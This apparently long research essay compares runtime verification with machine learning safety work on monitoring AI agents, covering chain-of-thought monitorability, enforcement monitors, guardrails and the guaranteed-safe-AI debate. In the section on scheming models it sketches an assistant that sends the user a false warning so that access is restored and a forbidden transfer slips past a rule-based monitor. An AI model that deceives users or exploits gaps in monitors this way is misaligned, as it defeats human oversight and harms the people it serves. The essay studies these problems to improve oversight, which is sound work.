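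The three chain-of-thought papers also shouldn't count as three independent observations. Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah co-wrote two of them, and two of them cite the third, by Korbak and colleagues. All three cite very little old work. Korbak and colleagues' oldest reference is from 2017, and 32 of their 43 references are from 2024 or 2025. Emmons and colleagues cite nothing from before 2023. Authors who read almost only recent work will miss papers from 2000 to 2005 in any field, including most of those in machine learning. Schulz takes 13 of his 59 references from LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where runtime verification researchers rarely publish.

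That explanation doesn't work for the 2021 agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues cite David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739, a collection of sayings by a Roman slave, a handbook on analysing hardware failures and a 1984 report on safety in the purchase of aircraft. They evidently looked well beyond machine learning for ideas about safety, and the engineers they drew on study accidents and organisations. The agenda's zero for runtime verification is probably the most informative in the table, because its reference list is so broad.

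### What a missing citation can prove

The zeros mean at least that someone who looked up the references in any of these five papers would not find a runtime verification paper among them. This matters for graduate students entering the field, because reference lists are one of the main ways people learn what already exists. A student who read all 503 works could still believe that nobody had a theory of monitors.

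We can't infer from the zeros what the authors knew. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that software safety methods would carry over to machine learning, so they may have left such work out deliberately, but they may equally never have come across runtime verification. Their doubt applied to software methods in general, and nothing in the paper indicates that they had considered runtime verification and rejected it.

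A missing citation also doesn't prove that an idea is missing. The 2021 agenda cites a 2018 paper on making reinforcement learning safe through human intervention, in which a person watches an agent as it learns and blocks catastrophic actions. Runtime verification researchers would call that enforcement, with a human as the monitor. The idea could have reached machine learning through a chain of papers that no longer mention its source, but it is also simple enough that people in both fields could have thought of it separately, and a reference list doesn't show which happened.

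### Does citation run more one way than the other?

All five papers in the table come from the machine learning side, so answering this question would require the same count for a matching set of formal methods papers. The available evidence from the runtime verification side is the content of two papers, which suggests that researchers there pay some attention to machine learning, but not much to safety research on monitoring.

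Runtime verification researchers who monitor learned systems have to read at least some machine learning, if only to describe what they are monitoring. Henzinger and colleagues point out that their problem has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, the "sim-to-real gap" between a simulator and the real world. Ferrando discusses a broad survey on the safety and trustworthiness of language models, but not chain-of-thought monitoring or probes on a model's activations. He writes of language models that "only outputs (and limited internal signals such as probabilities) can be observed". That is a fair description of a model rented from another company, but it is wrong for a developer, who can read the model's full reasoning and its activations. Ferrando's paper appeared in the same year as Korbak and colleagues' paper. On this evidence, the formal side was also missing relevant work.

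Even a complete citation count would need to be corrected for the size of each conference. Roytburg and Miller collected 15,407 papers from five years of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, which is about 3,000 a year. The runtime verification conference publishes fewer than thirty a year. If papers at each conference cited the other in proportion to how much it publishes, the share of runtime verification references going to NeurIPS would be about a hundred times the share of NeurIPS references going to the runtime verification conference. A lopsided count could therefore arise even if the two groups were equally willing to read each other.

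## Do the fields mean the same things by the same words?

Differences in vocabulary may explain some of the missing citations. A search for "monitorability" or "alignment" returns papers from both fields, but they are mostly about different things. Relevant papers can also be missed, since a search for "runtime enforcement" won't find those that use "guardrail" or "reference monitor" for much the same technique.

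### Monitorability as a property of a rule

In runtime verification, a rule is monitorable if observing a system can settle whether the system obeys it. In an often-cited 2006 definition, Pnueli and Zaks call a rule monitorable after a finite trace s if some finite continuation of s would lead to a final verdict, true or false.

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, point out that this definition covers only a rule together with a particular trace. To call the rule itself monitorable, researchers have to add one of two conditions:

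- Standard version: after every finite trace, some continuation would still allow a final verdict.
- Weaker version: at least one finite trace allows a final verdict.

Most researchers use the standard version and attribute it to Pnueli and Zaks, although the original paper seems closer to the weaker one.

Policy A forbids transfers after the user has revoked access. It passes the standard test because, whatever has happened so far, the user could revoke access next and the assistant could then make a transfer, which would make the verdict false.

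The rule "p happens infinitely often" fails even the weaker test. In symbols it is □◇p, where ◇ means "now or at some later point". Let p be "the assistant checks the account for fraud". After any finite trace, the assistant could still satisfy the rule by checking every day for ever, or violate it by never checking again, so no finite trace decides the rule. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) show the same for the rule that every request must eventually get an acknowledgement, which has the same form as "every payment is eventually confirmed". They conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for such a rule.

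That conclusion assumes that the run never ends. If every session with the assistant ends and the monitor can observe the end, the monitor can then decide whether any given rule was broken, as Aceto and colleagues note about finite traces in general. Many agent tasks end, so this limit probably matters less for agents than for a server that runs for years. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) also note in *Towards Partial Monitoring* that a rule can become monitorable, or stop being monitorable, when engineers learn more about how the system behaves.

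Ferrando and Cardoso also give an example that passes the weaker test and fails the standard one. A robot inspecting a nuclear site must eventually go to a decontamination zone if it measures high radiation, and must keep inspecting the tanks for ever if it measures medium radiation. After a high reading, the monitor can reach a final verdict once the robot goes to decontamination, but after a medium reading it never can. Their monitor therefore has a fourth verdict, "give up", which it outputs as soon as no continuation could lead to a final verdict, so the robot can use the memory and computing power for something else.

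Even within runtime verification, researchers disagree about which rules are monitorable. "No failure ever occurs, and success eventually comes" is monitorable in the standard sense, because a failure would prove the rule broken. Other definitions, including Schneider's, exclude this rule because they admit only safety properties. Aceto and colleagues order the definitions by how much they require of a monitor. The least demanding definition requires only that the monitor never give a wrong verdict. Every rule is monitorable in that sense, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is never wrong. Seven years later, Amjad and colleagues still call the meaning of "monitorable" "a murky question".

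### Monitorability as a property of a model's reasoning

Researchers who monitor chains of thought use "monitorable" to describe an experimental result. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour monitorable for a class of monitors if a monitor in that class detects it more accurately on held-out test cases than a baseline, such as always giving the most common answer. They distinguish this from faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A monitor can fail on faithful reasoning if it lacks knowledge of the subject, and can succeed on reasoning that nobody has shown to be faithful.

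Researchers in this field also disagree about what "monitorability" describes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats it as a property of the model under study, independent of the monitor's capability. But the paper's main score comes from the error rates of one monitor, the language model Qwen2.5-32B. Emmons and colleagues say that monitorability depends on the monitor, which seems right because a poor score could mean either that the reasoning reveals little or that the monitor reads it badly.

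Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate these two explanations mathematically. Let X be the prompt, Z the model's reasoning, and Y the fact that the monitor should detect, such as whether a transfer was unauthorised. They imagine the best possible monitor and ask how much the reasoning helps it:

δ = (best accuracy from X and Z) − (best accuracy from X alone)

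0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information, which measures how much reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. Suppose that, for one prompt, the assistant makes an unauthorised transfer in 20% of runs. The best monitor that sees only the prompt always answers "no" and is right 80% of the time. If the reasoning always reveals the plan, the best monitor that also reads it is right every time, so δ is 20 percentage points. If the reasoning looks the same whether or not the assistant makes the transfer, the mutual information and δ are both zero. In the first case the bound is about 100 percentage points, far above the actual 20. The bound is most informative when the mutual information is close to zero.

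A real monitor falls short of the ideal for two reasons. It may wrongly predict what the model will do after such reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. It may also fail to recognise an unauthorised transfer even with complete information about what the model did, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to cause most failures with current models.

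This ideal monitor brings the two notions of monitorability closer together, since both concern whether an observation contains enough information to settle a question, however clever the observer. In runtime verification, this follows from the logic of the rule and the events that can occur, so researchers can work it out before running the system. Training a system cannot make □◇p decidable from a finite trace, for example. For a chain of thought, it depends on how a particular model writes its reasoning, so training can raise or lower this kind of monitorability, as Anwar and colleagues show.

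A rule can also be monitorable in one sense and not the other. Policy B, which forbids sending personal data to an unapproved recipient, is monitorable in the logical sense because one forbidden message violates it permanently. But a monitor that fails to classify the note about dialysis as personal may do no better than the baseline. Conversely, a monitor might use the assistant's reasoning to predict quite well whether the assistant will keep checking for fraud. But to score those predictions, researchers would have to replace "infinitely often" with something they can observe, such as "every day this month", and that new rule is also monitorable in the logical sense.

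### Alignment with a system, or with people

In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger and colleagues start from a weakness of formal verification. Engineers often prove that a probabilistic model, such as a Markov chain, satisfies a specification. The proof says something about the real system only if the model describes that system accurately. Henzinger and colleagues call this accuracy alignment and measure it while the system runs:

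1. The model assigns a probability to each possible next state.
2. The system moves, and the monitor observes the actual next state.
3. The monitor scores the prediction and updates an average score and an interval around it.

One of their scoring rules is the Brier score. For predicted probabilities y and an observed outcome x, it is

ℓ(y, x) = Σ (y(x′) − [x′ = x])²

where the sum covers every possible outcome x′, and [x′ = x] is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model of a coin gives heads a probability of 0.8. It scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 when the coin lands heads and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 when it lands tails. If the coin is actually fair, the expected score is 0.68. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5 on every toss.

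The monitor doesn't know the coin's true probability, so it can only estimate the expected score from the tosses it has seen. It outputs an interval from Lₜ to Uₜ after each toss t, with the guarantee

P(for every t, Eₜ lies between Lₜ and Uₜ) ≥ 1 − α

where Eₜ is the true average expected score so far and α is an error probability that the user chooses. "For every t" is the demanding part. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, whereas here the user can look after every toss and stop at any moment. With α at 5%, the formula in the paper gives a margin of about 0.47 after 100 tosses of the coin above, 0.10 after 1,000 and 0.03 after 10,000. After 1,000 tosses, a typical interval would run from 0.58 to 0.78. All of it lies above 0.5, so the user could conclude that the model predicts worse than somebody who says "50%" every time.

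A single score is hard to interpret, because even a perfect model scores 0.5 on a fair coin and 0.32 on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Henzinger and colleagues therefore add a monitor that compares two models on the same observations. In their experiments, it often identified the better model after a few hundred steps.

In AI research, alignment usually means something else. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the common description, which is ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word has to say what should be aligned, and with what. They find three main answers in machine learning:

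- The AI's measurable behaviour should match its developers' intentions.
- AI systems, in the social settings where people use them, should meet an outside standard, for instance by not making inequality worse.
- Very capable future systems should not pursue goals that would lead them to take control from people.

These aims can conflict. Making a language model invent fewer facts serves the first aim, but it also makes the model more capable, so researchers who worry about the third may object.

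For Henzinger and colleagues, alignment would mean that a description matches the system it describes. When the two disagree, the natural remedy is to correct the description, whereas in AI alignment it is to change the AI or how people use it. The word "model" also differs, referring to the description in their work and to the AI itself in AI alignment. Suppose an assistant steals from every tenth transfer, and a Markov chain correctly predicts this. The chain is well aligned in Henzinger and colleagues' sense, although the assistant is badly misaligned in the usual one. The two ideas could still be useful together, since a proof that an assistant follows its user's wishes is worth little if it rests on an inaccurate description of the assistant.

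### Safety, specification, verification and trace

The table covers the words that are most likely to confuse a reader who moves between the fields.

| Word | Runtime verification | Machine learning safety research | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitorability | a continuation could still settle the rule | a monitor detects a behaviour better than a baseline does | different concepts with a shared question |
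| alignment | a probabilistic model predicts a system accurately | an AI acts as people intend or value | different concepts |
| safety | every violation shows in a finite part of the trace | absence of harm | different concepts that overlap |
| specification | an exact description of the acceptable traces | any specific definition of desired behaviour | degree of precision |
| verification | a check of one run against a formal specification | any justification that a system meets its specification | scope and strength of evidence |
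| trace | the recorded events | often the model's written reasoning | naming |
| policy | a rule that the system must obey | the AI's way of choosing its next action | naming |

Safety is probably the most misleading of these words for an outsider. "The assistant never sends email on a Sunday" is a safety property, although breaking it would rarely hurt anybody. "If the user reports chest pain, the assistant eventually alerts a doctor" could save a life, but it isn't a safety property, because however long the assistant has waited, it could still send the alert later. Proving that a monitor can enforce a safety property therefore doesn't prove that the system is safe in the everyday sense.

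The differences over specification and verification are smaller. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines verification broadly enough to include "qualitative or quantitative justifications", so good test results could count. It also separates verification from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Runtime verification theory normally starts from an existing specification and leaves validation to whoever wrote it.

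In recent work on agents, "verified" can also describe the monitor instead of the agent. *Agenra* (2026) presents a system that checks an agent's proposed tool calls with a program whose functions have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The paper acknowledges that the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address from a compromised directory. A verified monitor could then approve an email to a stranger.

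Writers can avoid confusion over "trace" by saying "event trace" or "reasoning trace", but "reasoning trace" can also mean several things. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw text a model writes before its answer from the summary that some companies release instead. A summary can omit the model's doubts and corrections and add claims that the original doesn't support. Neither the raw text nor the summary would satisfy policy A, which requires a record of what the assistant did.

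The word "policy" can also cause confusion. Anwar and colleagues use "policy-as-monitor" for a set-up in which a language model monitors its own reasoning. A runtime verification researcher might expect the phrase to mean a monitor generated from a written rule.

### Shields, guardrails and reference monitors

A program that sits between an agent and the world and can block the agent's actions has several names. Runtime verification researchers call it an enforcement monitor, or a shield if it is used with an agent that learns. AI engineers call it a guardrail, and security researchers call it a reference monitor.

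*Kairos* (2026) uses "reference monitor" for an agent monitor that is always invoked, tamperproof and small. The first two conditions closely match Schneider's assumptions that the monitor receives every relevant event and that the program can't interfere with it. *ConfGuard* (2026) says the dominant pattern of defence for language-model agents is a deterministic policy outside the model. Its own monitor, built for agents that schedule machine maintenance, rejects values that are inconsistent with a physical model of the machine. Most of this counts as runtime enforcement under another name, and the different name mainly makes the work harder to find.

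*Tether* (2026) monitors agents that type commands into a terminal, where the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. It watches the resulting requests to the operating system, infers abstract actions such as "read" or "copy", and checks its rules on those actions. Because inference and checking are separate stages, developers can improve the first without rewriting the rules. The MaC researchers had separated event definitions from rules in much the same way in the 1990s. A designer who searched only for the term "reference monitor" could easily miss that earlier work.

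"Guardrail" is less exact than the other names. It can refer to a fixed rule about tool calls or to a trained classifier, and the Singapore Consensus also uses it for non-agentic AI systems that oversee agents. A buyer therefore can't tell from the name alone whether a product guarantees that a rule holds or only makes violations less frequent.

The verdicts of these systems can look more alike than they are. *Kairos* describes a monitor that can hold an action's effects in a staging area, as an edit automaton can hold back a transfer. Its policy can release or defer each effect, and the paper marks "defer" with a question mark, the usual symbol in runtime verification for "inconclusive". A monitor for policy A is inconclusive because the assistant might still break the rule later. *Kairos* needs more than yes and no because its monitor often can't determine whether the user authorised the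 current action. More events may never resolve that doubt, so somebody may have to ask the user.

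## Why did the fields stay apart?

At least five explanations for the separation are plausible. Each one leads to a different prediction:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Object: learned systems gave a formal monitor nothing to check | Contact begins wherever a learned system takes discrete, recordable actions |
| Evidence: one field wants guarantees and the other wants measured improvement | The fields work separately even when they share a problem |
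| Expected failure: one field expects faulty programs and the other expects scheming models | Formal monitors assume a program that isn't trying to evade them |
| Institutions: funders, training and places to publish differ | People trained in both fields combine them, and contact follows money |
| Reputation: AI researchers think formal methods fail in practice | Safety agendas leave formal methods out or dismiss them |

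Several of these explanations could be true at once. Most of the evidence concerns formal methods in general, of which runtime verification is a small branch.

### Was there anything to check?

A formal monitor needs a specification and a trace of events, and early language models had neither. In an online discussion titled *Why don't people use formal methods?*, a commenter who had once been close to the formal methods community gave the standard explanation that people in AI safety worry because they can't write down what they want an AI to optimise, and formal methods typically require them to.

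In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) show how hard the problem is for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts the chatbot may not have, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

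Formal methods researchers got involved early where learned systems took discrete actions. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys their work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Much of it uses shields, the enforcement monitors from the previous section. An engineer supplies a rule, such as "two robots should never collide", and a model of the agent's surroundings. A program works out which actions could never lead to a violation, and the shield blocks the rest. One group wrote 43 such rules for 31 Atari video games. This fits the first explanation well, since the games had a definite set of moves and chatbots didn't.

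But machine learning safety researchers were studying the same kind of agent at the time. The 2016 agenda on accidents discussed robots throughout, and in 2019 its first author, Dario Amodei, helped produce Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for agents that must learn without causing damage. Könighofer and colleagues considered Safety Gym unsuitable because it reflected the AI community's perspective and not the requirements of runtime enforcement. Both fields had something to check and still worked separately, so the first explanation is incomplete.

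Most of runtime verification also suited robots poorly, because blocking the last event of a violation may be too late when a robot is already sliding towards a wall. A shield therefore needs a model of the robot's surroundings. Blocking the transfer is enough to enforce Policy A, which forbids transfers after the user has revoked access, so tool-using assistants suit the classical theory better than robots did.

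### Guarantees and averages

Könighofer and colleagues observed that the two communities approach safety differently. Formal methods researchers aim for absolute or probabilistic guarantees that hold at all times, while AI researchers try to make a system as safe as they can without reducing its performance.

Suppose two groups work on a warehouse robot. One trains a detector for unfamiliar scenes and reports that collisions fell from 5% of runs to 1%. The other proves that its shield permits no collisions as long as the shelves, floor and other robots behave as its model describes. The first group doesn't know what will happen in a warehouse unlike those it tested, and the second doesn't know how often its model will be wrong. Each would struggle to use the other's result as a baseline.

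The survey describes several practical obstacles. Machine learning researchers compare methods on shared benchmarks, but formal methods researchers had "only first traces" of a standard set, and even their own experiments were hard to compare. They usually reported how much a monitor slowed the system down and how rich its specification language was. Neither measure shows how often a monitor blocks harmless actions, which anyone deploying an AI system would want to know. Most AI researchers also wanted methods that worked without a model of the environment, while most formal methods required one.

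A guarantee can be converted into a percentage, but only with a measurement that the proof doesn't supply. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version of the calculation. If a model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system obeys its rule for n steps in that model, then

P(the system obeys the rule in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 61% after 5,000. Somebody has to estimate ε from experience.

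Test results need similar care. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a little generous, because if failures are independent, a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. It would take about three million miles without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%. The figure also applies only while driving conditions stay similar, and they might change if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

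The two standards overlap somewhat. Some shields already accept probabilities instead of certainty and, like ProbGuard, use a threshold that lets an engineer trade some safety for performance. The Atari shields checked only a limited number of moves ahead, and the argument for them was that they produced the safest agents yet built for those games. Dalrymple and colleagues rate both kinds of evidence on one scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at 9. Only levels 8 and above count as strong guarantees.

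Still, this difference was probably the main reason the fields stayed apart while both were working on reinforcement learning. Researchers in both fields studied the same kind of agent and had many of the same concerns, but neither field produced results in a form the other could readily use.

### Faulty programs and scheming models

Runtime verification began with programs that contain mistakes. Many machine learning safety researchers are more worried about a model that understands what its overseers want and works around them. Dalrymple and colleagues use this worry to argue against relying on tests, because a deceptive model could recognise them. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, raise the related concern that honest reports of a model's confidence in its own decisions may be harder to obtain if the model can plan a deception.

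Formal monitors mostly don't depend on a cooperative program, so this difference probably didn't keep the fields apart. Könighofer and colleagues write that formal methods usually treat the AI as a black box "whose actions might be adversarial". A shield blocks an unsafe action whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. Likewise, a monitor for policy A stops a forbidden transfer whether the assistant has misread an instruction or is trying to steal.

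A scheming model is a bigger problem when it can use actions the specification doesn't cover. After losing access, the assistant could email the user a false warning that the rent payment will bounce unless access is restored. Policy A permits that email and, if it allows the user to restore access, also permits the transfer that follows. A monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning might detect the plan, while one that checks only the order of revocations and transfers would not. Fear of scheming is therefore a good reason for safety researchers to have put so much effort into reading chains of thought, but it doesn't justify ignoring a theory of how to block actions.

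### Funders, training and places to publish

Nobody seems to have systematically compared the two fields' funding, training or publication speed, so the evidence for an institutional explanation consists mostly of individual cases.

The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, calls computer science "more of a confederation of loosely related communities" than a coherent field. Its specialist groups have been the main centres of activity since the 1970s. Haigh traces formal methods partly to an invitation-only working group whose founding chairman wrote that it avoided reports and voting and usually kept no minutes. In such a discipline, researchers in two specialities can ignore each other for decades without any particular cause. The later contact between runtime verification and machine learning safety may therefore need more explanation than their separation.

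Researchers in the two fields also argue in different places. Much of the dispute over guaranteed safe AI, described below, took place in a recorded talk, forum posts and the comments beneath them. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, tried to answer the talk on YouTube and LinkedIn, but neither site accepted comments longer than a paragraph, so he posted his reply under Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Someone who read only conference proceedings would have missed the whole exchange. Publication speed may matter too, though the evidence is only indirect. The safety papers examined earlier cited mostly recent preprints, while the runtime verification conference publishes once a year.

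The best-documented case of a funder bringing formal methods and AI safety together is Safeguarded AI, a programme run since mid-2024 by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Ammann's revised programme plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, describes work on mathematical modelling, proof tools and applications, with run-time monitoring as one smaller item. The programme shows that funding can bring the two fields into contact, but it is harder to establish whether a lack of funding kept them apart earlier.

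The evidence on training fits the institutional explanation less well. If the fields had stayed apart because safety researchers never learned formal methods, those who had learned them should have introduced them to safety research, but some became critics instead. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, maintained a testing library used by about a million developers and spent much of a PhD on related questions. A commenter who broadly agreed with him had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, which aims to generate programs from specifications. The commenter quoted earlier on the missing specification also knew the formal methods community well.

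### The reputation of formal methods

Formal methods had an image problem long before AI safety existed. Haigh recalls that the computer scientist Cliff Jones subtitled his 1980 book "A Rigorous Approach" because the publisher had warned that the word "formal" would halve its sales. The sequel replaced "rigorous" with "systematic".

Haigh also suggests why the image of formal methods doesn't improve. He suspects that "formal methods" in practice means doing things with logic or mathematics that most programmers can't understand. Once a technique becomes part of an everyday tool, people stop calling it a formal method. Compilers and relational databases both rest on mathematical theory that once looked daunting, but hardly anyone now counts them as successes for formal methods.

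Similar doubts appear in AI safety, beyond the problem of the missing specification. A commenter in *Why don't people use formal methods?* compared the available tools to the early programming language FORTRAN and expected few people to use them by choice until they became much more convenient. The 2016 agenda described formal verification as often not feasible for modern machine learning, and the 2021 agenda expressed doubt that software safety methods would carry over.

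Other safety agendas included formal methods, which counts against this explanation. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark made verification one of the main topics of their 2015 paper on research priorities, which accompanied an open letter on beneficial AI. Critch and Krueger list that paper among their predecessors and make formal verification the third of their 29 research directions. They argue that testing alone isn't enough, because nobody wants to find out by experiment whether a system will overthrow human society.

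Critch and Krueger also applied a lesson from machine learning to formal methods, five years before the recent work on agents. Machine learning researchers keep some data out of training so that they can test a model on examples it has not seen. Critch and Krueger similarly recommend keeping some formal specifications secret from developers, because developers who can run every check may fix only the problems that the checks detect.

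In that section, however, they cite research on proving facts about neural networks, proof assistants and verified compilers, and don't mention runtime monitors. They may have left monitors out because they were thinking about human extinction, for which an alarm after the event is useless, and so looked for assurance before deployment. A monitor that blocks actions would have met part of that need. Safety researchers had thus heard of formal methods well before 2025, but mainly as a way to prove things in advance.

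### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The 2024 proposal continued this interest in proof. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as specialists in formal methods such as Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a powerful AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
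- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model

They compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade once they had a better theory. They also want runtime monitors to check that the world model's assumptions still hold and to hand control to a backup system if they don't.

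Hatfield-Dodds says that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. The first objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, largely agrees but replies that nobody planned to verify the parameters. Omohundro describes the alternative as a gatekeeper. The AI can use any computation, but it must supply a proof with its answer, and a simple program releases the answer only if the proof is correct. I think this fully answers the first objection.

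Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is harder to answer. A world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson, another critic, made the same point using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Ammann quotes him as saying that engineers had a guarantee that the landing software would run correctly, but no guarantee that the rover would land.

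Ammann answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it covers everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't.

The two sides applied this idea to machines that synthesise DNA, which somebody could use to make a dangerous virus. Dickson argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposed a cruder check, which compares each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and rejects the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. In Omohundro's still simpler version, a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine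 makes only those.

These replies require very different amounts of science. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That is a fair objection to any scheme that has to predict biological effects, even roughly, but it doesn't apply to looking up a sequence on a list. The list makes the guarantee easier by leaving the difficult judgement to the board. Policy B, which forbids sending personal data to an unapproved recipient, handles recipients the same way.

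Dickson also accused the proposal's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't rely on a zero failure rate, and the proposal supports this. The proposal allows a bound on the probability of harm, or even an estimate that improves with more computation.

The critics' strongest point is probably about scope. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids. In a comment under her essay, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted and turned down co-authorship. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.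 Another commenter thought this was unfair because the proposal had been published less than a year earlier.

In the same comment he called run-time monitoring "an excellent idea", but said it was pointless for anyone who believed they already had a guarantee. I think he was wrong about that, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. Still, his praise shows that one of the best-informed critics of formal guarantees in AI safety had no objection to monitors.

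The British programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme has turned to strengthening society's defences, beginning with cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million from machine learning research to proof and modelling tools. One of the people running the programme explained in an interview (ARIA, 2025) that they expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without its help. Faster AI progress has therefore helped the technical side of the proposal, while the political side has become harder.

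### Do the objections apply to a log of tool calls?

Why the fields stayed apart depends on a distinction that Dalrymple and colleagues draw between two kinds of specification. One restricts a system's outputs given its inputs, and the other restricts what those outputs cause in the world. Only the second kind needs a world model. For example, "No transfer call after a revocation" restricts only outputs. A monitor for policy A doesn't guarantee that "the user never loses money unfairly", because that specification is about what happens in the world.

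The table applies the main objections to monitors that check policies A and B on a log.

| Objection to guaranteed safe AI | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can analyse billions of parameters | Doesn't apply, because the monitor reads only events | Applies to any language model that labels messages as personal |
| The world model may be wrong | Applies narrowly: the log must include every revocation and transfer | Applies narrowly: the log must include every message and the list must match the user's approvals |
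| Starting conditions are hard to measure | The monitor must start with the right bit | The monitor must start with the right list |
| Nobody can define harm exactly | Doesn't apply | Applies to "personal data" |
| The proof may describe a different machine | The deployed monitor must be the one the engineers checked | The same |

For policy A, the objections reduce to a few engineering tasks, none of which requires a theory of human biology or psychology. Policy B still has one of the serious problems, which is defining "personal data". Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for specifications written in logic whose predicates come from neural networks, and they place these in the middle of their scale.

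Hatfield-Dodds's third objection helps the case for checking logs. Some people hope to make AI safe by building it as a passive tool rather than an agent. *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls this unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that prompts the model for its next action and carries it out. That loop is ordinary software, and every action passes through it, so it is a convenient place to put a monitor.

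The objections therefore give safety researchers little reason to neglect runtime verification. They may still have led some to neglect it, if those researchers took "formal methods" to mean only proofs about the physical world. This is a guess, because I know of nobody who rejected log monitors on these grounds.

### Why did contact grow in 2025?

Whatever explains the timing must have changed shortly before 2025. Fear of scheming models doesn't explain it, because nothing suggests that this fear had faded by then. The reputation of formal methods may have improved as AI systems became better at writing proofs. Ammann reports that the best success rate on one formal mathematics benchmark rose from 26% to 63% in about a year. But a monitor for policy A doesn't need a difficult proof, so this explains new interest in verification better than new interest in monitoring. The same is true of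 ARIA's funding, which began at about the right time but went mainly to modelling and proof.

Monitoring changed most when language models began acting through tools, because their behaviour then included discrete events, and developers could state some important rules about those events exactly. Max von Hippel, who has a PhD in computer science and runs a company that works on formal specifications, argues in *Proofs, Not Prayers* for applying formal methods to AI safety, including monitors that enforce detailed access rules on an AI's actions. He concedes that such methods won't stop a model from teaching somebody to make a chemical weapon, which it could do in plain text without using tools.

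The two fields' standards of evidence also grew closer. Formal methods researchers lacked shared benchmarks in 2022, but agent researchers soon built some that could be used to score the new monitors. Kekatos and colleagues used AgentDojo, for example, and AgentSpec's designers used RedCode-Exec. A paper could now present a formal rule along with the attack and false-alarm rates that machine learning reviewers expect.

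Language models could already call tools in 2023, about two years before most of the work that combines the two fields. Some of the delay is the time it takes to do research and publish it. The rest may be because the benchmarks AgentDojo and RedCode-Exec did not appear until 2024.

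## Which ideas crossed between the fields, and which were missed?

A missing citation matters most when someone is worse off because of it, and Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found such cases in medicine. In the 1980s, some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported abnormally viscous blood in people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. Nobody had connected the two findings in print, so in 1986 Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients. In a later letter, he described a controlled trial with 32 patients, which suggested that fish oil improved their tolerance to cold.

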